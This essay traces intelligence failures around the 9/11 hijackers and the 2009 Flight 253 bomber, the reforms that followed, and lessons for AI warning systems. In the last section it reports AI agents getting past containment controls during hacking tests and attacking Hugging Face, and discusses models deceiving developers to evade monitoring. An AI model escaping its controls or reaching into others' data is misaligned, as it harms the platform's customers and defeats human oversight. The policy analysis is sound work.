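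Everyone involved said they did not remember the report, and the inspector general could not establish why the CIA held it back. The Bin Laden unit had no general rule against informing the FBI. Between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, the unit issued more than 1,000 reports of the same kind, most of them to the FBI.

About three hours after adding her note, Michelle cabled several CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation". Investigators could not confirm this, and she did not remember who had told her. Her cable made the omission harder to notice, because anyone who read it had reason to think that the FBI was already dealing with the visa.

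A CIA officer stationed at FBI headquarters also told two FBI supervisors about Mihdhar's trip. He then emailed colleagues a detailed account of what he had said, in case the FBI later complained. He had read about the visa, but his email did not mention it. The FBI noted that the CIA had the lead and would get in touch if "a domestic angle arose". The visa was such an angle, but the FBI did not know about it.

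At least eight people opened a cable or draft that mentioned the visa, including all four FBI employees then working in the Bin Laden unit. So many readers should have been a safeguard. Suppose each of the eight had only a 20 percent chance of following up, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83 percent

But these readers were not independent, because each could assume that Michelle or her supervisors had dealt with the visa. Anyone who saw her cable had a written reason to think so. The FBI employees also needed permission to pass on CIA information, even by telephone.

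On January 8 Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok. CIA officers there got the news too late to follow them from the airport. On January 14 the head of the Bin Laden unit told his superiors that the men had gone to various countries and that officials were still tracking them, but the commission found no sign that anyone was. Officers had put the names they knew on a Thai watchlist, but nobody alerted the FBI or the American immigration service. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on January 15.

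### The March 2000 cable

In early March, after prodding from Kuala Lumpur, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. They did not know that Mihdhar had been on the same flight. Another CIA office replied that it had read their cable "with interest". Several people in the Bin Laden unit opened the cable but took no action, and none of the unit's FBI employees opened it. The desk officer who had followed the trip in January was no longer responsible for it, because officers in the unit did not handle a case from beginning to end.

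Nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist, which embassies and border officers used to spot suspected terrorists. In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) argues that this was because the CIA had never been in the habit of watchlisting al Qaeda members and had no formal training in how to do so. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that he thought watchlisting was "not incumbent" even on the Bin Laden unit.

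Mihdhar and Hazmi did little to hide. In San Diego they used their real names to rent an apartment, open bank accounts and get California driver's licenses, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone book. They took flying lessons, and in late May 2000 they rented a room in the home of an FBI informant. An agent with Hazmi's name and a reason to look in California could have started with the state's license records. Mihdhar left the country in June, but Hazmi stayed.

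The attack on USS *Cole* that October gave the CIA a stronger reason to look for them. An al Qaeda member known as Khallad had helped direct it. In January 2001 an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI looked at two photographs from Kuala Lumpur. He did not recognize Mihdhar but was 90 percent certain that the man in the other picture was Khallad. The man was actually Hazmi, but Khallad had also been at the Kuala Lumpur meeting. Mihdhar now had an apparent link to the bombing, yet the CIA did not resume its search for him.

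The FBI did not hear about the identification. Its agent at the interview did not speak the informant's languages, and the CIA officer usually did not translate for him. The officer reported the identification only in an internal CIA document, which the agent could not see. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that the FBI had known from the start, but the 9/11 Commission concluded from a wider set of records that it had not.

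### Zone defense and man-to-man

In mid-May 2001, John, the deputy chief named in the note about Dwight's report, went back to the old cables. He was now a CIA representative at FBI headquarters. He read that Hazmi had gone to Los Angeles and wrote to a CIA analyst, "Dave", that "something bad was definitely up". But he did not ask whether any of the travelers were still in the United States, because he was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia.

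John later explained this with two terms from sports. The CIA played "zone defense", in which each officer guards an area, while the FBI played "man-to-man", in which an agent follows one suspect wherever he goes. When Hazmi flew from Bangkok to Los Angeles, he left the area that the CIA officers were guarding. An FBI agent would have kept following him if the FBI had known about him.

Putting people from different agencies in the same office, as reformers often suggest, did not get the information about Mihdhar to the agents who could have used it. John, a CIA officer working inside the FBI, and Dwight, an FBI agent working inside the CIA, both had the information. Dwight lacked permission to pass it on. John had no authority over anyone at the FBI and was looking for something else.

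### The June 11 meeting

John's questions did lead to a meeting. He gave three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to "Jane", an FBI analyst working on the *Cole* bombing, and told her that Mihdhar was in one of them. On June 11 Jane, Dave and "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the Bin Laden unit, took the photographs to the bombing's investigators in New York. No supervisor helped prepare the meeting.

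Jane wanted to know whether the agents could see Fahd al Quso, a *Cole* suspect, in the photographs. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. Jane could not tell them much. She had found the NSA reports connecting Mihdhar to the suspected facility in the Middle East, but they carried a restriction on sharing them with criminal investigators. The agents knew the facility from their work on the embassy bombings, so the connection would have interested them at once.

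Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa and planned visit to New York, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and the supposed identification of Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said that a CIA analyst was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new American visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

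### The wall

The restriction that stopped Jane was part of "the wall", the FBI's name for the separation between intelligence and criminal investigations. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a special court could approve a wiretap or search if the target was probably an agent of a foreign power. The wall was meant to keep prosecutors from using these warrants to avoid the requirements of criminal law. Someone outside the criminal case had to screen any material from FISA surveillance before passing it to criminal investigators.

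The court added restrictions after learning of many errors in the FBI's applications. It required the NSA to mark any intelligence that came from FISA surveillance. The NSA said that checking each report would cause delays, so it marked all its counterterrorism reports. FBI analysts then had to ask permission before showing any of them to criminal investigators, even those that had nothing to do with FISA.

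The NSA said it usually answered requests for permission in one to five business days. Jane had been planning the meeting since May 24, so she probably had time to ask. The wall also does not explain why Dave kept quiet, since the CIA had learned about the visa from a passport, not a wiretap.

### The search of August 2001

That summer John asked Mary to go through all the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on July 24 and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa that day. On August 21 she reached the March 2000 cable about Hazmi and understood immediately what it meant. The next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on July 4. It had no record of Hazmi leaving, but they assumed he had left with Mihdhar in June 2000.

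At Mary's request, the Bin Laden unit asked the State Department to put both men on its watchlist, and the department did so on August 24. By then they were already in the United States, so the watchlist could help only if they left and came back, or if someone used it to look for them inside the country.

Jane took charge of the domestic search. She telephoned an agent in New York and drafted a formal request, but did not send it until August 28. Although she wrote that she wanted him to start as soon as possible, she marked the request "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days, until September 27.

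One of the *Cole* agents read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall prevented this because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand. Jane answered that she had not made the rules.

Jane had misunderstood the rules. The agents could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the NSA had already agreed to let them use its information. Her mistake kept the FBI's most experienced al Qaeda investigators out of the search.

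The FBI assigned the search for Mihdhar to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism request. He checked New York records and the hotel listed on Mihdhar's entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to the Los Angeles office. Nobody above the deputy chief of one section at FBI headquarters had discussed the search in any detail, so no senior official could connect it with the summer's threat reports or assign more people to it.

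### Phoenix and Minneapolis

The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case also stalled inside the FBI. Kenneth Williams, the agent in Phoenix, sent his memo to headquarters and the New York office on July 10, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005). He suspected that bin Laden was sending students to American aviation schools, and he proposed listing the schools, contacting them, discussing his theory with the intelligence agencies and getting visa information on applicants. The headquarters managers he wrote to did not see it until after September 11, and the New York office took no action.

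Moussaoui's flight school in Minnesota reported him to the FBI on August 15, partly because he had paid for his course in cash, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006). The immigration service arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agent on the case suspected him of intending to hijack an airplane and wanted to search his laptop.

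FBI headquarters thought there was too little evidence for a criminal search warrant. To get a FISA warrant, the agents had to link Moussaoui to a foreign power. French officials connected him with a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the bureau's lawyers did not think this was enough. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up", a supervisor there agreed and said he was trying to stop a hijacker from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

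Better evidence existed, but the FBI got it only after the attacks. On September 13 Britain reported that Moussaoui had been at an al Qaeda training camp. Ahmed Ressam, who was by then cooperating with investigators, also recognized him from the Afghan camps. The commission thinks either fact would have settled the argument over the warrant.

### The missing attending physician

The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, the chapter that proposes reforms, argues that the underlying reason the hijackers were missed was that "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case." A manager would have drawn on intelligence from any agency, assigned tasks, checked progress and quickly taken obstacles to someone who could remove them. Most discussions of this history blame poor information sharing, a failure to "connect the dots" or the missing watchlist entries, which the chapter calls "the symptoms,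 not the disease."

The 9/11 Commission Report compares the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs for the same patient, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team. Each officer in the Mihdhar case could therefore do their own job while no one dealt with the whole problem.

Commissioners asked the CIA's managers who had been in charge. James Pavitt, who ran the agency's spying operations, said that everyone involved was responsible, but especially the officers in the field. Cofer Black, head of the Counterterrorist Center, recalled that the case was one among many and "not heavy water yet". The head of the Bin Laden unit did not think it was his job to direct officers. He had not noticed when the tracking collapsed, and thought his overworked staff might have eased off after the millennium alert.

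The commission also distinguishes cooperation from joint action. When agencies cooperate, one of them defines the problem and asks the others for help, as happened at the June 11 meeting. Jane wanted to identify Quso, so the people in the room discussed her photographs and never pooled what they knew about Mihdhar. If they had met to plan a joint investigation of the Kuala Lumpur travelers, someone would have had to ask where those travelers were.

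Some managers did have formal responsibility, and the CIA's inspector general rejected the idea that a failing system excuses them. The *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) recommended that a board review the managers whose positions should have led them to notice and correct the problems. This is compatible with the commission's finding that no one was in charge. Black and the head of the Bin Laden unit could not command the FBI, but they could have ordered their own officers to watchlist Mihdhar and send Dwight's report.

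### Zegart's explanation

Zegart argues that the agencies worked this way because they had failed to adapt to the end of the Cold War. During that war, their main enemy was the Soviet Union and they had little need to keep foreign terrorists out of the country. She attributes the failure to adapt to cultures that resisted new tasks and technology, promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure that gave nobody the power to move resources to match priorities.

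The FBI made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but on September 11, 2001, only 6 percent of its staff worked on it. New agents got more vacation time than counterterrorism training. The FBI could not search its case files by computer for the words "flight training school", which helps explain why it did not connect Williams's memo with Moussaoui's arrest.

Officials had received plenty of advice about such weaknesses. Zegart examined a dozen major unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001 and found 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 of them, or about 10 percent, and took no action on 268. These numbers show that the agencies resisted change, but not that the changes would have exposed the plot. Betts warned that fixing one weakness can create another.

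Zegart also lists 11 missed opportunities for the CIA and 12 for the FBI. The commission lists ten in all, seven of them about Mihdhar and Hazmi. The Justice Department's inspector general describes five points at which the FBI could have learned more about the two men. The totals probably differ mainly because the three divide the same events differently, so they are a poor measure of how close the government came to stopping the attack.

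Zegart's explanation complements the commission's, since agencies organized around the Soviet Union had little reason to appoint someone to follow a suspect from Malaysia to California. But her explanation does not fully account for why their behavior changed from month to month. The same unreformed agencies had shared information widely during the millennium alert, partly because the arrests received heavy news coverage.

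The Mihdhar case also limits what the commission can conclude from that alert, because one important fact did not reach the FBI despite high-level attention and heavy information sharing. Dwight wrote his report in the first days of January 2000, while the FBI's emergency center was running around the clock. Officers told investigators that they were flooded with information and that misunderstandings happened easily under those conditions.

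### Would an owner have acted?

Someone in charge of the case could probably have assembled the information. Mary did it part-time in four weeks, with no special powers, and the immigration service answered her within a day. This makes the case an exception to the pattern Dahl sees, in which agencies haven't collected the vital information before an attack. Here the agencies had collected enough to look for two of the men in the plot, though they had not discovered the plot itself.

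Access to the information would not have been enough. John read much the same cables in May and focused on Malaysia, while Mary asked where the men had gone. If the case had been assigned to someone responsible for Southeast Asia, that person might have made the same mistake as John.

The CIA defined the job badly in another way when it searched for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the attacks. He was under indictment for an earlier plot, so the CIA gave his case to a branch that tracked down fugitives. In June 2001 an informant indicated that he was recruiting people to go to the United States. In August the Bin Laden unit learned that his nickname was Mukhtar, a name the CIA had already connected with possible terrorist plans. Nobody put these facts together, because the branch's job was to catch him, not to analyze what he was doing.

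The Moussaoui case did have someone in charge, a Minneapolis agent whose authority was limited. He had Moussaoui in custody, a correct theory about hijacking and his supervisor's support. But he needed headquarters to seek a search warrant, and headquarters would not let him send his full report to the Federal Aviation Administration. The acting head of his office also decided not to take the dispute higher.

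Tenet had the rank that the Minneapolis agent lacked. He learned of Moussaoui's arrest before the FBI's acting director did, but he left the case to the FBI and did not raise it with the bureau or the White House. A manager expected to overcome this kind of division between agencies needs authority in both, or quick access to someone who has it.

The reason to act was weakest in January 2000, when Mihdhar was a suspected al Qaeda member with a visa. A busy manager might have decided, as Black apparently did, that other cases mattered more. No one has shown how many similar travelers the CIA was following, or how many other reports it never sent to the FBI. Dwight asked a contractor to delete several unrelated drafts that February, so unsent drafts were not unusual. But telling the FBI about the visa would have taken almost no effort, and was worth doing even if Mihdhar was unlikely to be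 dangerous.

By January 2001, an official in charge of the case would have had much better grounds for a search, because Mihdhar was now connected with the *Cole* bombing. He was abroad and would need a new visa to return. The commission thinks the government might have caught him when he applied for the visa in June or when he arrived in July. Hazmi was still in the United States.

Finding the two hijackers might not have stopped the attack. The commission doubts that watchlisting alone would have stopped it, because neither man was one of the pilots and al Qaeda replaced other recruits who could not enter the country. The FBI might have learned more by letting the two men in and watching them patiently, but it could also have lost track of them.

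An arrest in late August might have had a bigger effect, since al Qaeda would have had little time to adjust. The commission says that the government could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that detaining them might have been enough to derail the plot, although some FBI witnesses said that agents could only have followed them onto their plane. But the commission thinks that even a much larger search starting on August 23 would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time.

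## The reforms after 9/11 and the bomb attempt of Christmas Day 2009

The 9/11 Commission wanted cases like Mihdhar's to have a manager. In its example, which resembled his case, the NSA discovers that a suspected terrorist is on his way to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. A new center would work out who he was and where he might go next. It would assign tasks to the CIA abroad, to border officers and to the FBI, and then check that they carried them out. If an agency head objected and nobody could settle the dispute, the president would decide.

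In December 2004, Congress established the National Counterterrorism Center in law and created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian man carried a bomb onto a flight to Detroit, although his father had warned an American embassy about him.

### What the commission proposed

The government had set up a joint office for analyzing terrorist threats in 2003, but under its rules the office had no authority over operations. The CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security also had their own terrorism analysts, and the 9/11 Commission thought there were too few experts for so much duplication. It proposed a National Counterterrorism Center that would take over many of the CIA's analysts and also plan operations for the whole government. The model was the military's joint commands, where one commander plans for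 units from several services. The center would not make policy or carry out the operations.

The commission had seen other bodies end up with "great nominal authority and little real power". To avoid this, it wanted the center's head to have a say in choosing the counterterrorism chiefs at the CIA, the FBI and other departments. It acknowledged that the plan might concentrate too much power in one place.

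A national intelligence director would supervise this center and the agencies. Until then, the head of the CIA had been responsible for the other agencies' performance, but he could not control their money, hire or fire most of their senior managers, or set common standards for their staff and computers. The new director would have all three powers.

The commission's third proposal was to make sharing information the normal practice. Agencies shared it only with people who could show a "need to know", which assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need it. Under the proposal, an agency would first write each report in a form that as many people as possible could read, and keep the details of its sources separate. Readers who needed those details could ask for them, and the network would record who had seen what.

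### What Congress created

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 followed the commission's design but left out some of the powers:

| | Commission's proposal | 2004 act |
|---|---|---|
| Center's analysis | Main responsibility, with many of the CIA's analysts | "Primary organization" for terrorism analysis, but the CIA kept its own center |
| Center's planning | Plans joint operations, assigns them to agencies and tracks progress | Similar duties, called "strategic operational planning" |
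| Center's command of operations | None | None |
| Center's say over other agencies' counterterrorism chiefs | Its head must agree to the choice | None |
| Director's control of money | Receives the national intelligence budget, divides it and can move money to new priorities | Prepares the budget, but can move only limited sums without an agency head's consent |
| Director's say over agency heads | Approves nominees and submits them to the president | Recommends a CIA director and must agree to nominees for several other agencies |

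In any year the director could move less than $150 million out of a department or agency, and less than 5 percent of its intelligence funds, unless its head agreed. The act also told the president to carry out the reform without taking away the legal powers of department heads. Most of the large technical agencies, including the NSA, stayed inside the Defense Department, so the defense secretary remained a strong rival to the new director. The act ordered a government-wide system for sharing information and an official to manage it, but each agency still owned its databases.

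### The father's warning and the Yemen plot

On November 18, 2009, the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, went to the American embassy in Abuja. According to a review by the White House (2010), he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and said his son planned to travel to Yemen. Embassy officials recommended putting the son on the No Fly List, which would have kept him off any flight to the United States. They told the consular staff that they suspected "involvement with Yemeni-based extremists".

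Abdulmutallab already had an American visa, but the State Department at first thought he did not, because somebody had misspelled his name. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) concludes that a search by passport number, or one that allowed for different spellings, would probably have found the visa.

Other agencies were meanwhile collecting information about al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the network's branch in Yemen. Most of the relevant reports arrived between mid-October and late December. Some described the group's plans, and some partly identified a man whom officials later believed to be Abdulmutallab. Analysts had also warned in finished reports that the group might attack the United States. This warning was strategic, and the father had supplied a name that could have helped make it tactical. But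 in December the analysts were focusing on imminent attacks against Americans in Yemen, and none of them connected his son with the partly identified man.

The decision about the watchlist depended on that connection. The National Counterterrorism Center entered Abdulmutallab in its database of known and suspected terrorists. To restrict his travel, officials would have had to add him to the government's main watchlist and then to one of two shorter lists, one for extra searches at airports and one that barred people from flying. Staff at CIA headquarters and at the center decided they had too little evidence to put him on any of these three lists. They also believed the rules did not let them give extra weight to the embassy's recommendation.

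Some offices therefore left the question to others. The State Department relied on the intelligence agencies to say whether a visa holder was dangerous. The center's watchlisting staff normally processed the information they received without looking for more, and the analysts who could have looked were mainly working on Yemen. A thorough search of existing files could have produced the evidence the watchlisting staff lacked. The CIA had assigned one of its regional divisions to find such reports but had not given it adequate tools, and the division did not search the other databases. The CIA's counterterrorism staff searched for the name, but too narrowly to find the key reports.

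On December 25 Abdulmutallab tried to set off his bomb as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 approached Detroit. The bomb caught fire without exploding, injuring him and two other passengers. The crew restrained him. The senators who led the committee, Feinstein and Bond, said the attack "only failed because the bomb didn't explode".

### Fourteen failures

The Senate committee identified 14 points of failure, which fall into groups by agency:

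| Agency | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| State Department | It did not revoke the visa. |
| CIA and the center | They did not place Abdulmutallab on any watchlist. |
| CIA | It did not send reports to all the CIA offices that needed them. A regional division did not search other databases. The agency did not circulate a key report outside until after the attack. Its counterterrorism staff made too narrow a name search, and its analysts did not connect the reports they had. |
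| FBI | An analyst could not open relevant reports because somebody had set up her computer account wrongly. |
| The center | Its analysts did not connect the reports, and its watchlisting staff did not look for more evidence. |
| NSA | It did not pursue some chances to collect more information, and it did not nominate Abdulmutallab for the database on the basis of a partial identification. |
| Several agencies | Analysts did not connect or circulate reports that partly identified him, and they concentrated on threats in Yemen. |

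The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Intelligence officials repeatedly told it that these reports were among thousands and that other threats had seemed more pressing.

Investigators disagreed about whether information sharing had failed again. The White House review concluded that it had not, because analysts at both the CIA and the center could have read all the relevant material. The Senate's list shows that this was true of those two agencies but not of everyone. The CIA report that stayed inside the agency might have helped analysts elsewhere who were following Yemen, and the FBI analyst could not read reports in her own bureau's systems. Two Republican members of the committee who had taken part in Congress's inquiry into September 11, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, rejected the intelligence director's claim that this failure was unlike that of 2001.

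Information sharing had still improved a great deal. In 2000 the FBI did not know about Mihdhar's visa, while in 2009 two agencies could have assembled the case without asking anyone's permission. The White House described their overlapping duties as "intentional redundancy", meaning one could catch what the other missed. But both were short of time and concentrating on Yemen, so they were likely to miss the same thing.

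### Whose job it was

Congress had tried to settle who was in charge by making the center the primary organization for analyzing terrorism. But the Senate Intelligence Committee found that no agency thought it was its job to follow every terrorist threat. The White House similarly concluded that no part of the government had taken responsibility for the threat reports about this plot and followed them through, and that its own security staff had not noticed the gap.

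The center denied that the job was its alone, telling the committee in March 2010 that "no one entity within the IC [intelligence community] has sole responsibility" for connecting the dots, or for failing to. It regarded tracking threats as a team effort and told the committee's staff that it mainly wrote high-level assessments and supported senior policymakers. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest. Chambliss and Burr answered that overlapping work is a useful check but no substitute for giving one agency final responsibility.

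The center's position makes some sense. The CIA had its own legal duty to analyze intelligence, and an agency that accepts sole responsibility may give others an excuse to stop looking. But the center could have accepted the main responsibility, which the law gave it, without accepting all of it. It also had access to every intelligence database and to law enforcement records, which no other intelligence agency had.

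### Owner, capacity or bad luck

Nobody was managing Abdulmutallab's case in the way the commission had imagined. The law named an institution, but the institution did not give any person or office the job of following minor threats. The case therefore shows that a statute does not by itself put somebody in charge. It provides little evidence about how well a real case manager would have done.

Lack of capacity explains part of the failure. The committee found that the center had too few analysts working on threats to the United States from the group in Yemen. Analysts there and elsewhere had to search many separate databases on top of their daily work, and the center relied on their memories to connect reports.

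More staff might not have been very expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that embassies send 1,000 warnings like the father's each year, that one concerns a real bomber, and that a thorough search takes four hours. Searching for all 1,000 people would take 4,000 hours, about a year's full-time work for two analysts. Barring them all from flying would be much harder to justify, because 999 of them would be harmless. The searches could have shown which people warranted a ban.

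The center's lack of authority mattered less. It could not revoke a visa, and the committee recommended that its director be able to propose revocations to the State Department. But the center never reached the point of needing another agency's help, because its analysts had not recognized the danger. In Moussaoui's case, by contrast, an agent recognized the danger but could not get a warrant.

The White House favored a third explanation, that a sound system had let one case through. It said that the agencies' "countless other successful efforts" showed there was no need to reorganize them again. Most of those successes are secret, so outsiders cannot work out how often the system failed. The review was also preliminary, and John Brennan, who led it, had been the center's first acting director. Some of the 14 failures look like accidents, such as the misspelled name and the faulty computer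 account. But the center normally made no one responsible for lesser threats, and this would have affected any plot that analysts had ranked too low.

The government responded mostly by filling that gap. The White House called for a process to track each important threat and hold agencies accountable for following every lead. In 2010 the center set up a Pursuit Group of analysts to follow obscure leads. A month after the attack, Thomas Kean, the former chairman of the 9/11 Commission, said the bomber had in a way done the country a favor. ODNI's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) opens with that remark. A panel of four current and former national security officials under John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA, produced the report. It endorsed three of the Senate committee's secret recommendations but opposed one that would have given more people access to certain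 counterterrorism information.

### Critics and defenders of the reorganization

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had doubted the reform from the start. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) he argued that the commission's proposals did not follow from its own history of the attacks. He thought surprise attacks were very hard to prevent under any structure, and that putting the agencies under one director would add a layer of bureaucracy and weaken competition between different views. He did, however, want a domestic intelligence agency separate from the FBI.

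In *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011), Paul Pillar, the former intelligence official who stressed the strategic warning before September 11, argued that the reorganization was misguided. He thought it met a public demand for a visible remedy, while the larger problems were the natural limits of intelligence and the choices of policymakers.

Flight 253 supports their doubts about how much a new structure can achieve. It is weaker evidence for Posner's fear of centralization, because the CIA and the center were both still doing the same work. The commission had wanted to move many of the CIA's analysts into the new center, so the commission's supporters could say that Congress had only partly carried out its proposal. Pillar's emphasis on policymakers also fits this case poorly, because no senior official received a warning about Abdulmutallab and ignored it.

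Kean and Lee Hamilton, the commission's former vice chairman, defended the reform by distinguishing the sharing of intelligence from its analysis. According to ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010), they told a Senate committee that the attempt reflected a failure of analysis and that improving analysis was the most urgent need. This fairly describes what happened at the CIA and the center. But the commission had asked for more than better sharing. Its main complaint in 2004 was that nobody managed the case, and that was true again in 2009.

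### The center and the director's office in 2026

Both bodies still exist, but the director's office is much smaller. It once had more than 1,000 people, while the commission had imagined several hundred. Tulsi Gabbard, who became director in 2025, cut the staff by about 40 percent, according to *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* (Banco, 2026). Her office also had a dispute with the CIA, which stopped contributing to some of the office's joint assessments. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had long favored shrinking or abolishing the office.

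Gabbard left in June 2026. President Donald Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence background, and said he wanted the office to shrink further. Within days, Pulte dismissed six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. These cuts partly fit Betts's prediction that reforms would decay, but he mostly expected decay through neglect, whereas these leaders deliberately cut the office because they thought it was bloated.

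Joe Kent, the confirmed director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March 2026 in protest against the war with Iran (Kim, 2026, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*). ODNI's *National Counterterrorism Center* page names Joseph Weirsky as acting director and lists the two jobs the 2004 act gave the center, analysis and planning. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that came out of committee in May, has a section on limiting the center's domestic activities. The commission had designed the center to work on both foreign and domestic threats, so a strict limit would undo part of its purpose.

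Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became director of national intelligence in August. He wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the 18 agencies, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). He also canceled a plan to put a private dining room in the office of the person in charge of the President's Daily Brief. By November he was asking some of the people sent back to their agencies to rejoin the office, according to an NBC News report quoted in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026).

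Later that month Clayton became acting head of the White House cyber office in addition to his duties in intelligence and AI, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In 2004 the commission had complained that the old post of director of central intelligence combined at least three jobs, and that managing the agencies was usually the one that suffered.

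## What these cases imply for AI warning systems

Companies that develop advanced AI have to warn about their own products and often have to respond themselves, whereas intelligence agencies warn governments about what other people are planning. In July 2026 some 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models, and the models had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

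California law already required AI companies to report "critical safety incidents". But the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### Where warnings about AI come from

Before a company releases a model, its researchers test what the model can do, such as break into a computer network. Once people are using the model, staff and software monitor its behavior, and employees or outsiders can report incidents. Tests mostly give strategic warning, because they show that a model could cause harm but not who will misuse it or when. Monitoring and incident reports are more specific, but they may come after the damage has begun. Monitoring can also miss the behavior it is meant to catch.

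Most of this evidence starts inside the companies. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and it lets government bodies check what they claim. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, since governments that act too early may choose the wrong rules and those that wait may leave people exposed. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties:

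| What the developer provides | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from a new model | The public | By the time it releases the model |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
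| A report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

The law lists the subjects that a company's framework covers: how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it would respond to a critical incident. The company chooses what to promise on each subject.

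The public cannot get the incident reports through records requests, and companies may be able to hide what they call trade secrets even from legislators, according to CalMatters (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed incident-reporting laws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary 2025 EU code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

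*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass it to agencies and companies able to prepare defenses. SB 53, which came later, allows the Office of Emergency Services to forward incident reports but does not require it to find someone who can respond.

Wohlstetter, Betts and the 9/11 Commission were not writing about AI, so applying the intelligence cases to these arrangements requires inference. Researchers have made and experimentally tested one related comparison, between teams of AI agents and human groups in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else.

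### Choosing indicators that come before the harm

The 9/11 Commission thought the CIA's Counterterrorist Center should have applied four steps to attacks with aircraft, including choosing indicators of such an attack. AI companies covered by SB 53 are better placed, because they must say in advance how they will recognize a dangerous capability. This should make it harder to explain away a bad test result.

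The law's definition of a critical safety incident is less useful as a warning. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
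- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. The others are worth investigating, but like the first bombs at Pearl Harbor, they come too late to serve as indicators. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths and took place during a test, which probably explains why the state did not count it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law does not require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

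The confidential summaries partly fill this gap, because companies have to assess the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. But the summaries come only every three months, so they are of little help with an attack that lasts three days.

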